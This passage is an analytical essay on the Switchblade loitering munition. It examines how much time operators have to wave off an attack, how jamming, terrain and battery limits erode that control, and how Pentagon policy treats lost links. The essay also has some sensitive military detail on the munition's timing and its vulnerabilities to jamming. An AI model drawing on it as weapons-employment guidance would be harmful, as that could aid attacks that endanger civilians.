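| 2 seconds before impact | 89 m | 111 m | 156 m |

The 1.5 seconds is a reasonable assumption, equal to the top of the range that Miralles allows for the human operator alone. Nichols's four seconds may already include the time the command takes to reach the munition, in which case the 244 meters includes that time twice. But an operator who is surprised, tired or unsure can easily need longer than 1.5 seconds.

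The Army required the munition to let its operator recognize a person at 250 meters by day in clear weather, when flying at a height of 100 meters. The operator's last chance to react in time came at 244 meters. If a munition only just met the standard, it would reach that point at full attack speed a little over a tenth of a second after a person became recognizable. The Army hoped for recognition at 500 meters, which would add nearly six seconds.

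Calling off an attack is harder in the dark. The minimum standard for night required only that the operator be able to recognize a vehicle, such as a sedan or a pickup, at 200 meters, which is inside the 244 meters. The Army listed recognizing people at night only as a goal. A particular Switchblade may well have better cameras than the minimum required, but the Army was prepared to accept a weapon whose night camera might show an approaching car too late for a wave-off.

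The time available to call off an attack also depends on when the operator commits to the dive. A dive that starts 400 meters from the truck lasts nine seconds, and the operator must notice any reason to stop within the first three and a half. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a dive that starts 240 meters away leaves no time to notice something new and stop. Miralles envisages dives that begin 2 to 30 seconds before closest approach, and the shortest of these would be too short for a wave-off, however quickly the operator reacted.

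The Switchblade 600 attacks faster, at 185 kilometers an hour. If the same deadline applied to it, its operator would need to see the problem from about 283 meters away. AeroVironment's announcement of the 600 doesn't give a deadline, and the Army's requirements are for the smaller weapon. The 600 is heavier and has larger wings, so it might need more or less time to pull up.

### A passer-by and a surrendering soldier

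Suppose the operator has committed to the fuel truck and a woman is standing behind a wall nearby. With the four-second deadline and 1.5 seconds of delay, the operator can't call off the attack in response to anything that happens in the last 5.5 seconds before impact. The woman can walk about 8 meters in that time. A running child can cover more than 20 meters, and a car at 50 kilometers an hour about 75.

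These distances can guide the operator's search before the dive. The operator has to check the area around the truck as well as the truck itself, because anyone within about 20 meters could reach it after the operator can no longer stop the attack, and so could a car that is still well down the road. An operator who has zoomed in to read the truck's markings may not see them. The wave-off works best when someone comes into view early in a long dive and helps little when someone steps around a corner near the end.

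An operator can save some time by deciding in advance to wave off if any new person appears, without trying to work out who it is. This will sometimes spare a Russian soldier who was a lawful target. Waving off usually means making one more pass, whereas an operator who pauses to study the figure on the screen may run out of time to stop the attack.

Calling off an attack is harder when the target is a soldier trying to surrender. The laws of war protect a soldier in a trench from attack once he has clearly given up, and a wave-off can save him if he raises his hands while the munition is still circling or has only just begun its dive. But he has to know it is there. AeroVironment advertises that the Switchblade is hard to see and hear, and Miralles notes that cutting the motor's power in the dive makes it quieter still. A soldier who first notices the munition when it is 200 meters away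 has about four and a half seconds left, and by the time the operator has seen his gesture and reacted, the deadline for a wave-off has passed.

Raised arms are also difficult to interpret. The Army's 250-meter standard is for recognizing that a shape is a person, and raised arms are a finer detail. The soldier could be surrendering, shielding his face or aiming a rifle at the munition. If the operator needs three seconds to decide instead of 1.5, he has to see the gesture from 311 meters away.

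The operator is unlikely to get help in time when deciding whether to call off an attack. In 2012 Naureen Shah, a human rights specialist at Columbia Law School, told the Los Angeles Times that larger drone strikes involved teams of lawyers, analysts and military staff, whereas Switchblade "delegates full responsibility to a lower-level soldier on the ground". Shah was worried about the decision to attack, but her concern applies more strongly to the decision to stop. A commander on the radio might have time to discuss whether a truck is worth striking, but not whether a person who has just appeared beside it is a civilian.

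### An abort without the operator

The software that lets Miralles's aircraft break off an attack by itself compares successive camera frames. One version aborts if the share of pixels that have become much brighter or darker over a few frames exceeds a threshold. Another uses a Fourier transform to measure the fine detail in part of the image and looks for a sudden jump. Both tests can concentrate on the area around the target tracker's mark. The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary flicker in mostly clear weather does not trigger an abort.

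The examples in the patent are a helicopter that flies between the munition and its target, a smoke screen, and a vehicle that drives behind cover. Miralles adds that an abrupt change may mean the tracker has been following the wrong thing. In each case the munition has lost sight of what the operator chose, so calling off the attack is sensible. The software would also do this faster than the operator, since it needs no radio link and no reaction time.

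The invention Miralles describes would do little to protect a woman who walks into view from behind a wall, because she changes few pixels and its tests cannot tell a person from a shadow. A soldier who raises his hands changes even fewer. If the threshold were low enough to detect either of them, the munition would break off its attack whenever a branch moved. Software that recognizes people could do better, but it would be a different invention, and it would have to work from the same distant, shaky picture that the operator sees.

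AeroVironment has continued to patent the idea. A 2019 continuation of Miralles's patent covers an abort on the user's command, with the munition staying out of the closed cone during its dive so that it can still escape. Another, granted in January 2023, covers an abort that the onboard software starts. This suggests the company sees some value in the feature, or at least in keeping competitors from using it.

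No public evidence shows that any Switchblade in service can wave off an attack automatically. AeroVironment's 2020 announcement and the Army's requirements and budget papers all describe the wave-off as something the operator does. AeroVironment advertises the wave-off prominently and would have good reason to mention an automatic one, so the versions sent to Ukraine probably lack it, though secrecy could also explain why it isn't mentioned.

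### More than a dozen times in Afghanistan

The best-known evidence that operators use the wave-off also comes from Nichols, who told C4ISRNET that it had prevented civilian casualties in Afghanistan "on more than a dozen occasions." This is encouraging because it means that soldiers in combat saw a reason to stop and acted on it, but they were using the early 300 against insurgents who had little ability to jam their radios.

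The count comes from the official responsible for the weapon, and C4ISRNET's article does not explain how the Army arrived at it. Soldiers presumably reported the incidents, but the article gives no dates, places or descriptions and does not mention whether anyone outside the Army checked the reports. Nichols also declined to discuss how many Switchblades the Army had sent to Afghanistan or the details of their use, and readers cannot judge whether a dozen is a lot without knowing the number of attacks.

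The possible share of Switchblades called off varies widely depending on how many troops fired. The Los Angeles Times reported that special operations units had tested about a dozen in Afghanistan in 2011 and that more than 50 would follow in the summer of 2012. If troops had fired only the 75 that arrived late in 2012, a dozen wave-offs would mean that they had called off roughly one munition in six to protect civilians. A later press account put the number of Switchblades in Afghanistan at more than 4,000 by the end of 2014, and a dozen out of 4,000 is 0.3 percent. The larger number is doubtful because the Army's 2022 budget exhibit lists only 2,654 munitions delivered under its program in all earlier years, although other services and emergency purchases may account for some of the gap. Troops also would not have fired every munition they received.

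Nichols was talking about casualties that the Army might have caused with mortars and other weapons that cannot be called back. But a patrol without a Switchblade would not always have fired a mortar at the same target, and might have held its fire if it knew that civilians were close by. Nichols praised the weapon for letting troops attack in places where nearby civilians would otherwise have ruled out an attack. Some of the people the wave-off protected may therefore have been in danger only because troops had a weapon they considered safe enough to use near them.

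It is also unclear what counted as a wave-off. Gizmodo, citing an earlier Army Times article, quotes an Army official praising the ability to "wave off a target after launch", which would include attacks that the operator cancelled before the dive. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch* (2022) similarly describes a hypothetical soldier who sends a Switchblade after a sniper, finds the sniper gone, and aborts the mission. If Nichols's dozen includes cases like these, it is better evidence of the value of looking before attacking than of anyone's ability to stop a dive with a few seconds to spare.

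Nichols's count covers only the occasions on which the wave-off worked. In other cases, an operator may have seen a civilian and pulled the joystick too late, or may not have noticed the civilian until the recording was played back. The count is enough to conclude that the wave-off has probably saved lives, but not to estimate how reliably it does so. Of the missing figures, the number of failures would help most.

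### No documented case in Ukraine

Nobody appears to have published even a figure like Nichols's for Switchblade wave-offs in Ukraine, and no documented case seems to exist in English, Ukrainian or Russian sources. The claim that operators can call off attacks in Ukraine rests on the weapon's design and on the American experience in Afghanistan.

Ukrainian crews may call off attacks without the public learning of it. Military units publish videos of vehicles exploding, while a video of a munition pulling up and flying away makes poor publicity. If a crew called off one dive and hit the target on a second, the published clip would probably show only the second. Russian troops on the ground would see a small aircraft pass overhead but could not tell that its operator had called off an attack.

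Wreckage doesn't reliably show whether an operator called off an attack. After the first reported strike, in Kharkiv region, outsiders couldn't even tell from the remains whether the munition had exploded as intended. A munition that disarmed itself after a wave-off and later ran out of power might look much like one that a jammer had brought down.

Operators in Ukraine probably call off attacks for different reasons than American patrols did in Afghanistan. Those patrols often fought in and around inhabited villages, whereas most residents have left the places nearest the Ukrainian front. A Ukrainian operator may more often call off an attack because an apparent tank turns out to be a decoy or a wreck. Doing so saves the munition for a better target only if it has enough battery left to find one, and outsiders would learn little from it about how well the ability to call off an attack protects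 civilians.

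## What jamming takes away from the operator

After launch, the operator can send a Switchblade commands, including a wave-off, only by radio. Russian forces use jammers along much of the front in Ukraine. Link jamming cuts or degrades the munition's data link, so the operator may lose the video, the ability to send commands, or both. Satellite-navigation jamming keeps the munition from getting a GPS position, but the operator may still be able to see through its camera and steer it.

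People who report that a drone "was jammed" seldom specify whether it lost GPS or its data link. An operator who has lost only GPS can still see a bus and decide not to attack it, but if the data link fails after they commit to an attack, they may no longer be able to control the munition.

### The picture, the commands and the position

| What fails | What the operator loses | What the operator can still do |
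|---|---|---|
| Video from the munition | The ability to identify a target or see a reason to stop | Send commands without seeing their effect |
| Commands to the munition | The ability to steer, designate, commit or wave off | Watch |
| Both | All contact with the munition | Wait for the link to return |
| GPS position | Reliable knowledge of where the munition is | See, steer, designate, commit and wave off |

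Video and commands travel in opposite directions, so one can fail without the other. A munition over Russian lines is usually closer to Russian jammers than its operator is, so it may stop receiving commands while the operator still has clear video. The operator could then see someone walk up to the target during the dive and be unable to call off the strike. If only the video fails, the operator can still send a wave-off as a precaution. A unit that required this would lose some good attacks but avoid hitting people who arrived unseen.

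Interference can make the wave-off useless without cutting the link completely. If it delayed the picture by one second, a diving Switchblade 300 would cover about 44 meters in that time, so the operator would have to see a reason to stop from 289 meters away instead of 244. The Army required the camera to show a recognizable person from only 250 meters. If a munition just met that standard, its operator would recognize a passer-by nearly a second too late to stop the strike.

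Losing GPS mainly makes it harder for the operator to find the right place. An autopilot that has only airspeed and heading data can't measure how far the wind has pushed the munition. On a four-kilometer flight to a fuel truck, a crosswind of 5 meters per second would carry an uncorrected Switchblade 300 about 700 meters to one side. Over the 20 minutes that a Switchblade 600 needs to fly 40 kilometers, the same wind would push it 6 kilometers off course. These are worst cases, because an operator can steer by roads and rivers in the video, and software may be able to estimate the drift. But looking for landmarks uses battery power that the operator may later need for a second look at the target.

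The target tracker follows a vehicle by its image, so the munition may still hit it without GPS. The greater danger is that the operator picks the wrong vehicle before the dive. If a soldier has reported a Russian fuel truck in one village, the operator relies partly on location to identify it on the screen. A munition that has drifted 700 meters may be over the next village, where a similar truck is delivering fuel to farmers.

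Interference can also give the munition a false position, which is known as spoofing. This may be worse than having no position, because an operator who knows that GPS has failed will distrust the coordinates on the screen, while spoofed coordinates could seem to confirm that the operator has found the right target.

### Losing the link at different stages

If the link fails before the operator has designated a target, a semi-autonomous weapon should not attack anything. The munition might circle until the link returns, fly to a preset point, or carry on until its battery runs out. The crew will probably lose it. It may also come down somewhere unintended with its warhead aboard, although the warhead should be fairly safe if the operator has not yet armed it.

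If the link fails after the operator designates a truck but before committing to the strike, the tracker may keep following the truck while the operator sees nothing. If the picture returns thirty seconds later with the mark still on a truck, it could be a different truck that drove past the original, or people may have gathered around it. The operator should identify the target again, as after a wave-off.

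It would be more worrying if the munition attacked because the operator had already marked a target. The Department of Defense directive does not clearly rule this out, because it lets software time the shot at a target that an operator has selected for engagement. If the operator marked the truck only to keep it in view, they had not yet selected it for engagement, and the attack would fall outside the definition. If the mark meant "attack this truck when you can", the attack would probably fall within it. Designers and instructors therefore need to settle what a mark authorizes before crews use the weapon where they may lose the link.

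According to AeroVironment, Switchblade attacks only after a separate order from the operator, so losing the link matters most after that order. The tracker can then steer the munition into its target without the operator, and a wave-off command will not reach it. In effect, the operator can call off the attack only until the link fails, rather than until four seconds before impact.

If the link fails at the start of a nine-second dive, the operator can't respond to anything that happens before impact. In nine seconds, a person can walk about 13 meters, and a car at 50 kilometers an hour can travel 125. Miralles's patent allows for dives of up to 30 seconds, long enough for the car to arrive from more than 400 meters away. Without the link, a Switchblade operator has no more control during the dive than a Javelin gunner has after firing. The operator has had the advantage of seeing the target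 closely and recently, but bystanders' safety depends entirely on how well the operator checked the area before committing to the dive.

### Hills and blank screens

An operator can also lose the link without any jamming. Suppose the crew's antenna stands 2 meters above flat ground, the truck is 4 kilometers away, and a 40-meter ridge lies between them, 500 meters from the truck. A straight line from the antenna over the top of the ridge passes about 45 meters above the truck. Once the munition drops below that line, the ridge blocks its direct path to the antenna.

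In a 45-degree dive at 160 kilometers an hour, the ridge blocks the radio link about 1.4 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to call off the attack. In a 10-degree dive, it blocks the link about 5.5 seconds before impact, so the operator loses the last second and a half in which to call off the attack. A shallow dive gives the munition more room to pull up, but in hilly country it may also lose the link sooner. Radio waves bend a little around hills, so a real link might fade gradually, and an airborne relay could avoid the problem.

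If the screen goes blank near the end of a dive, the cause could be jamming, a ridge blocking the signal, or the explosion itself. A crew that assumes a hit may never find out that it had lost the ability to stop the attack.

### Whether a munition should continue without its operator

Engineers could make a munition break off its attack whenever it lost the link. This would protect someone who walked into the area after the link failed. But a jammer beside a Russian tank could then defeat every attack on the tank by such munitions. After pulling up, the munition would have no operator to direct it and might crash somewhere less safe than the place it had been about to hit.

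Continuing an attack after jamming cuts the operator's link is easy to defend when the operator has just had a clear view of a tank in an empty field, but much harder when the target is a truck in an inhabited village. Operators could take this into account if they could choose the munition's response before each attack, though they would have one more setting to get right under stress. AeroVironment's announcements don't mention such an option.

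The automatic abort that Miralles patented would work without a link to the operator, but it would probably fail to detect a person walking toward the truck. The Switchblades in Ukraine probably lack this feature.

### What is public about the 600 and the 300

The clearest public statement about link loss comes from Just Security, which describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 as able to pursue a selected target after losing the data connection. This description is part of one sentence in an article about policy definitions, and it does not specify whether the operator had only designated the "selected" target or had also committed. The article attributes the ability to the munition's "terminal guidance systems", which suggests the final dive, after commit. It describes only a capability, which crews may have been able to turn off.

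No comparable statement seems to be public for the Switchblade 300. It probably continues if it loses the link after the operator commits to an attack, since the Army's 2019 request called for a weapon that could finish its attack without operator input. But the request doesn't rule out software that would break off the attack when the link is lost.

For both munitions, several practical details remain unknown to outsiders:

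- how long the munition waits before it treats the link as lost
- where it goes if it has no target
- whether the warhead disarms itself
- whether the munition obeys a wave-off if the link returns in the middle of the dive
- whether the munitions sent to Ukraine behave like the American ones

AeroVironment has good reason to keep these details secret, since they would help Russian forces. Ukrainian crews may well learn them in training. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how far the company's assurances about operator control hold once the link fails. AeroVironment promises that the operator can wave off an attack, but that promise is incomplete unless the company also explains what the munition does when the command doesn't arrive.

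### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for lost communications, although the version it replaced did. The older version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were "degraded or lost", they could attack only targets that an authorized human operator had already selected.

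The old rule would not have preserved the operator's ability to call off an attack. It kept a weapon from choosing a new target on its own, but did not require it to drop its existing target when the operator could no longer supervise the attack. A Switchblade that lost its link after the operator committed it to the attack would have complied with the rule if it hit the truck the operator had selected.

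The nearest rule in the Department of Defense's 2023 text is more general. It requires testing, training and procedures to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attack within limits, including time and area, that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A munition without a link cannot obtain more input, so it would have to end the attack.

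However, the munition has to stop only if it can't keep within those limits, and it may still be able to after losing the link. A munition diving on the right truck, at the expected time and place, is still doing what the operator intended when they last had contact, but one whose tracker has lost the truck is not. The rule does not address an operator who changes their mind after the link fails, even though that operator would need to wave the munition off.

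A commander could deal with this by making a working link a condition of some attacks, such as those near a village. A munition that lost contact would then have to break off. The directive seems to permit this, since it allows for "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", but it leaves the choice to the commander. The munition would also need software that could break off the attack when the link was lost.

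Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, annotated the new one for the think tank CNAS. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023) notes that the limit on area is new, since the old text limited only time. The new text is also softer in one respect, because the old one called for measures to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way. Scharre's comments on the passage about semi-autonomous weapons do not mention the missing sentence on lost communications.

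The deletion may matter less than it seems, because a munition designed to start choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode and would generally need senior review. Scharre notes that the 2023 text made the need for review in such cases clearer. Still, engineers and testers can check an explicit rule about lost communications more easily than they can infer one from a definition. The revision the White House ordered in June 2026 would be a good opportunity to restore the deleted rule and to specify what a weapon should do when it loses the link after commit.

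The Pentagon expects its weapons to face jamming. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 directive repeats an earlier list of possible causes of failure that includes "communications degradation", jamming and spoofing. Weapons have to work against opponents who take realistic countermeasures, so testing them with a perfect link would not be enough. But the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and it gives no number for those levels.

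The Senate committee's draft defense bill would require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. An operator cannot manually control a munition that has lost its link, so the Pentagon would have to decide what a fail-safe means then. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the Pentagon recorded lost links in it, investigators could eventually learn how often munitions finished attacks without supervision. Ukrainian crews and their commanders have to decide for themselves how much unsupervised flight to accept.

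### Reports from Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

It's hard to tell how much of the decline in Ukraine's use of the Switchblade 300 after 2022 was due to jamming. Russian air defenses were also improving, units complained about the Switchblade's price and handling, and cheap Ukrainian drones were becoming plentiful.

The best-known figure for the scale of jamming comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, which estimated in spring 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, caused most of the losses, according to DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?*. The figure is weak evidence about Switchblade because the United States had pledged only about 700 of them in the first months of the war. Even if Russia had jammed all of them in one month, they would have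 made up only 7 percent of that month's losses. Many of the other drones lost were commercial models without military radios.

DefenseMirror's *Small American-made Drones Fail in Ukraine* (2024) summarizes an April 2024 Wall Street Journal report, "How American Drones Failed to Turn the Tide in Ukraine". Drone industry executives, Ukrainian officials and former American defense officials told the Journal that Russian electronic warfare caused navigation problems and losses among small American drones. They also said the drones were expensive, unreliable and hard to repair.

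The most prominent critic quoted was Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, an American company that had supplied hundreds of drones to Ukraine. He said the general reputation of every class of American drone there was that "they don't work as well as other systems". Bry had no obvious commercial reason to disparage American drones, so his remark is fairly strong evidence about their reputation, but it is weaker evidence about Switchblade, which Skydio does not make. DefenseMirror lists Switchblade among the small drones that Washington supplied, but its summary quotes nobody who had operated one. The navigation problems suggest satellite-navigation jamming, while the losses could have come from either kind of jamming.

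AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, responded on April 12 in *Switchblade’s Success in Ukraine* (Nawabi, 2024), objecting to the company's inclusion in the article. He wrote that thousands of the company's unmanned systems, "including Switchblades", were working in Ukraine in "the most demanding electronic warfare conditions", and that feedback from users had been overwhelming.

The reply does not refute the Journal's report. The "thousands" include AeroVironment's reconnaissance drones, and Nawabi gives no separate number or success rate for Switchblade and names no Ukrainian user. The statement cites new orders from the US Army and Marine Corps. These orders show that American buyers trusted the weapon, but they do not show how it performed under Russian jamming. Nawabi and the Journal's sources could both be right if jamming stopped many Switchblades and many others hit their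 targets.

The long-range strike on a Buk launcher in June of that year partly supports Nawabi, but it does not show that the operator still had a link at impact, because the munition could have lost contact during its dive and still hit the launcher.

Three months later, a pro-Russian Telegram channel called Russian Weapons claimed that Russian forces had intercepted several Switchblade 600s within a week. DefenseMirror's *Aerovironment Switchblade-600 Drones Downed over Ukraine* (2024) reported the claim and included a photograph of wreckage. The munition in the photograph showed no obvious damage from a weapon, so the channel attributed its loss to GPS jamming.

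The claim comes from one side in the war, and the reasoning behind it is weak. An intact body is consistent with GPS jamming, but also with link jamming, a dead battery or a mechanical fault. Even if the channel was right about the cause, the photograph could not show whether an operator could still see and steer the munition when it came down.

### Later accounts of the Switchblade 600

AeroVironment updated the 600's software and improved operator training, and according to later accounts, both changes made the munition more resistant to jamming. In October 2024, AeroVironment announced that it was delivering Switchblades to the US Army and allies with upgrades "based on real-time battlefield feedback". If better training helped, some earlier failures may have come from how crews used the munition as well as from its electronics. No published figures compare results before and after the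 changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

DroneXL's article, which appeared after an American trade show in October 2025 and draws partly on reporting by The Economist, is more critical. In it, Yuriy Borovyk, a Ukrainian drone developer, described Switchblades glitching under Russian jamming and doing little damage. Borovyk has relevant technical experience but, as a developer, may also have a commercial interest in the comparison. The article does not identify Borovyk as a Switchblade operator or say which model glitched or when, so the glitches may date from before AeroVironment's changes.

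The same article reports that Ukrainian special forces and intelligence units still use Switchblades against valuable stationary targets, including electronic warfare equipment. It also rates Switchblade as more resistant to jamming than the first generation of Ukrainian quadcopters that pilots fly by video. Jamming had therefore probably not made the munition useless. Choosing stationary targets also reduces the danger from a lost link, because a tracker can follow a parked radar more easily than a moving truck. Some danger remains because people can still walk up to the radar.

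Russian commentators still describe the Switchblade 600 as easy to jam. In October 2026 the military analyst Dmitry Kornev told the newspaper Izvestia that vulnerability to electronic warfare was one of the weapon's weaknesses, as the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported. The report gives no incidents or test results to support this, so the claim should count for little.

The reports, if accurate, establish that jamming sometimes keeps a Switchblade from working as intended. They do not show how often it takes away the operator's ability to stop an attack. Borovyk's "glitched" could describe a frozen picture, a lost GPS position or a failed dive. To learn more, an investigator would need an operator's account of what was on the screen, whether the operator had committed to the attack, and whether the munition still responded.

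Such accounts may be rare even within the Ukrainian military, because the most important cases are easy to miss. A crew notices when it loses a munition to jamming during the search. But if the link fails after commit and the munition destroys the right truck, the crew will probably record a successful strike. It has a reason to investigate only if it learns that the munition hit something else or that someone had entered the area. Reports of munitions lost to jamming therefore cannot show how many attacks continued without supervision.

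### Radio and GPS changes in the 600 Block 2

AeroVironment announced the Switchblade 600 Block 2 in October 2025 with changes aimed at both enemy and friendly jamming. An operator can lose a munition to either. Austin Johnson, a senior director at the company, told reporters that its discussions had covered both. In remarks quoted by DroneXL, he said that lessons about defeating jamming had gone into the Block 2 and the new, lighter Switchblade 400.

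The Block 2 finds its position using M-Code, an encrypted military GPS signal designed to resist jamming and spoofing better than older signals. M-Code does not protect the video or the commands, but if it works as intended, the operator can rely more on the coordinates on the screen and spend less of the flight looking for landmarks.

New Silvus radios are meant to protect the data links between operator and munition. The radios can relay one another's signals, so the operator may be able to keep in touch with a munition that has no direct path to the ground antenna. AeroVironment advertises "resilient Command and Control" in contested environments, but its announcement includes no test results or description of what the munition does if the network fails after commit. The data links are also encrypted, which helps keep outsiders from reading the video or sending false commands, but interference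 can still drown out a genuine wave-off.

AeroVironment is also making radios and GPS components easier to swap, according to the company's Brian Young. Losey reports that this is part of a general effort to let users adapt the weapon to different missions. Easier swaps could help in Ukraine, where a radio that works in spring may be much less effective by autumn. But Losey says the Block 2 was designed for the US military, and it is unclear whether Ukraine has received any.

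The Block 2 also carries more capable software for recognizing and tracking objects, which AeroVironment says works "even in GPS-denied or comms-degraded environments". This software lets the munition do more on its own while the operator is out of contact, but unlike the new radios, it doesn't restore the operator's video feed or ability to wave off a strike.

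## Flight time, workload and what Ukrainian crews reported

Even with a perfect data link, the battery limits how long a Switchblade operator can search and deliberate. Before it runs out, the operator has to fly the munition to the target, find and identify the target, check for bystanders and, if the first attack goes wrong, try again.

### The time budget

The shortest published flight time for the Switchblade 300 is 10 minutes. At its cruising speed of 101 kilometers an hour, the munition takes about 6 minutes to reach a target 10 kilometers away, which leaves the operator about 4 minutes over the target. Newer versions fly longer. Army Technology's *Switchblade Tactical Missile System, US* lists up to 10 minutes for the basic 300, 15 for Block 10C and more than 20 for Block 20. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300* (2022), a datasheet from two months before the first American pledge, gives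 15 minutes, so the first Ukrainian crews may have had about 9 minutes over a target at full range.

| Munition | Flight time | Distance to target | Time to get there | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, basic version | 10 min | 10 km | 6 min | 4 min |
| 300 Block 10C | 15 min | 10 km | 6 min | 9 min |
| 300 Block 20 | 20 min | 10 km | 6 min | 14 min |
| 300 Block 20, extended-range antenna | 20 min | 30 km | 18 min | 2 min |
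| 600 | 40 min | 40 km | 21 min | 19 min |
| 600 | 40 min | 60 km | 32 min | 8 min |
| 600 Block 2 | 50 min | 60 km | 32 min | 18 min |

These figures assume still air and a straight flight at cruising speed. Against a headwind of 8 meters per second, a 300 takes more than 8 minutes to fly 10 kilometers, and the basic version would arrive with less than 2 minutes left. AeroVironment gives most of its newer flight times as minimums, so a fresh battery may last a little longer, but a cold one will probably last less.

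A longer range gives the operator more time to think only if the crew doesn't use it to attack from farther away. AeroVironment advertises that the standard 600 can engage targets 90 kilometers away when one operator hands the munition to another. That flight takes 48 minutes at cruising speed, but the company advertises an endurance of only "40+" minutes. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) lists a range of 100 kilometers, which takes 53 minutes to fly, and an endurance of "50+" minutes. The batteries may well last longer than advertised, but an operator at those distances would have almost no time to search. A crew can gain time by moving closer, though this puts it in more danger. If a fuel truck is only 4 kilometers away, even the basic 300 arrives with more than 7 minutes left.

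A munition circling at a radius of 200 meters takes about 45 seconds per lap, so the operator gets five laps in four minutes. In that time the operator has to find the truck, study its markings, check the road for approaching cars, and decide whether to strike. AeroVironment advertises the Switchblade 300 as a one-person weapon, so the same person may also be steering, watching the battery and talking to the rest of the unit on the radio.

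The cameras on older 300s probably made this harder. The 2022 datasheet lists ordinary cameras facing forward and sideways, but an infrared camera only in the nose. An operator circling a target in daylight could watch it through the side camera, but at night would probably lose the heat image whenever the nose pointed away. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025), Block 20 has the panning camera, and its operator can attack directly from the circling flight. The operator no longer has to find the truck again in a different camera just before the dive.

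### Calling off an attack late in the flight

Suppose the basic 300 has flown 10 kilometers and the operator spends two and a half minutes finding and checking the truck, then begins the dive with 90 seconds of battery left. A farmer walks into view, and the operator waves off. If climbing and turning around take a minute, the operator has 30 seconds to see whether the farmer has gone, identify the truck again and complete a second dive, which is barely enough for one hurried attempt. With Block 20, the operator would still have more than 10 minutes and could wait for the farmer to leave.

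A late wave-off therefore often means losing the munition, and Russian troops may recover it. The Armourer's Bench's *Switchblade Loitering Munitions in Ukraine* describes a largely intact Switchblade 300 that Russian troops recovered on May 26, 2022, and suggests that it had run out of flying time or taken damage from ground fire. An operator who plans to detonate the munition in the air has to do so while the battery can still carry it somewhere safe.

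The price makes this loss worse, although published figures vary widely. *Loitering Munitions in Ukraine and Beyond* (Deveraux, 2022) put the Switchblade 300 at roughly $6,000. DroneXL now gives $60,000 to $80,000 for the 300 and $100,000 to $175,000 for the 600. The upper end for the 600 is credible, because *Loitering Munitions in Modern Combat* (Williams, 2025) cites a US budget request for 294 of them at $170,000 each. Deveraux's estimate for the 300 was probably much too low or left out costs that the later figures include.

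In theory, a munition's price should make crews more selective about launching it but should not affect the decision to strike once it is in the air. By then the crew has lost it whether it hits a Russian truck, a farmer's van or an empty field. But people often find it hard to ignore money they have already spent, and an operator may have to explain to a commander why a scarce weapon blew up over a field.

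No published account describes a Ukrainian operator hitting a doubtful target to avoid wasting a Switchblade, so the pressure to do so is inferred from the weapon's design and price. It would be strongest in the last minute of battery life, when the operator can no longer delay the decision. A high price could also make such strikes less likely, if it leads crews to launch only after someone else has identified the target. The best Ukrainian testimony suggests that crews do work this way.

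### A Switchblade 300 operator's account

The fullest account by a Ukrainian user is *About Switchblade 300* (Haraluzhniy, 2023), an interview with an anonymous operator. Militarnyi republished the interview a day later as *Switchblade 300 operator* (2023), so both articles rest on one person's account. The operator said that the Special Operations Forces, military intelligence and the SBU used the weapon.

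The operator found the 300 easy to fly. It corrects for wind, calculates its approach, and descends and accelerates near the target, while the operator makes small adjustments. That is somewhat more steering than AeroVironment's account suggests, which describes a tracker that steers the munition by itself. It is also mildly reassuring, because having to steer gives the operator, like a TOW gunner, a reason to keep watching. But the operator warned that adjustments are much harder in the final stage, when the camera is at a different zoom, than on the way to the target.

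If the munition misses, it circles, keeping the target in view with its side camera, and makes another automatic approach. It can repeat this for "as long as the battery allows". The Ukrainian operator's account comes close to describing the wave-off, but the purpose is to improve the aim, and the operator didn't mention sparing anyone.

The interview doesn't make clear who starts the second attack. The operator said at one point that the munition goes around by itself after a miss, and at another that it goes around once the person at the controls sees that it won't hit. It is also unclear whether that person has to commit to the attack again. If not, the munition keeps attacking the same target until someone stops it or the battery dies, and a passer-by who arrives between passes is safe only if the operator notices and intervenes. If each pass needs a new order, the passer-by is safe unless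 the operator gives one. A short flight time would then limit the number of attacks as well as the time to think.

The operator's main complaint about the controls was the camera's poor picture, which makes it very difficult to find a target, even for someone who knows which area to search. The operator believed that the designers assumed the crew would know exactly where the munition was going, and that its ability to loiter is not meant for reconnaissance. The minutes left at the end of the flight are therefore useful for confirming a target and making another pass, but a crew cannot count on finding anything new in that time.

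The complaint about the camera also weakens the case for live video as a safeguard. If operators struggle to find a truck on the video, they will also struggle to tell whose truck it is, or whether the person beside it is carrying a rifle or a shovel. The complaint dates from July 2023 and probably concerns older 300s. AeroVironment advertises high-resolution cameras on the Block 20, but no Ukrainian user seems to have publicly compared it with the older model.

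According to the interview, the munition sounds like a Mavic, a common Chinese quadcopter, and gets louder when it dives because the motor goes to full power. Miralles's patent, by contrast, describes cutting the motor in the dive. A soldier on the ground may therefore have slightly more warning than AeroVironment's advertising suggests, though perhaps only enough to take cover.

Training took two weeks, mostly on a simulator, and the operator thought half that time would be enough for most people. In 2022 FLYING's *Ukrainian Soldiers Trained in U.S. To Use Switchblade Drones* put the time needed at about two days. Both figures could be right if two days are enough to learn to launch and steer, and the longer course adds practice. According to the security website War on the Rocks, the standard course for pilots of FPV drones, the explosive quadcopters that Ukrainians fly through video goggles,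 takes about five weeks, and graduates still need experience on the job.

Williams points out that a simulator is especially useful for a single-use weapon, since every live practice shot uses one up. An instructor could also use a simulator to show trainees a child running toward the target as often as they liked. The operator didn't mention whether the Ukrainian course included such scenarios, or how much of it dealt with identifying targets rather than hitting them.

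Most of the faults the operator reported were on the ground, in charging systems and launch triggers that didn't always work. The operator said the munition flew stably, even under jamming, a better report than most small American drones have received. An unreliable trigger can make the crew miss a target that is about to move, but it doesn't reduce anyone's control over an attack, because a munition that fails to launch can't hit the wrong person.

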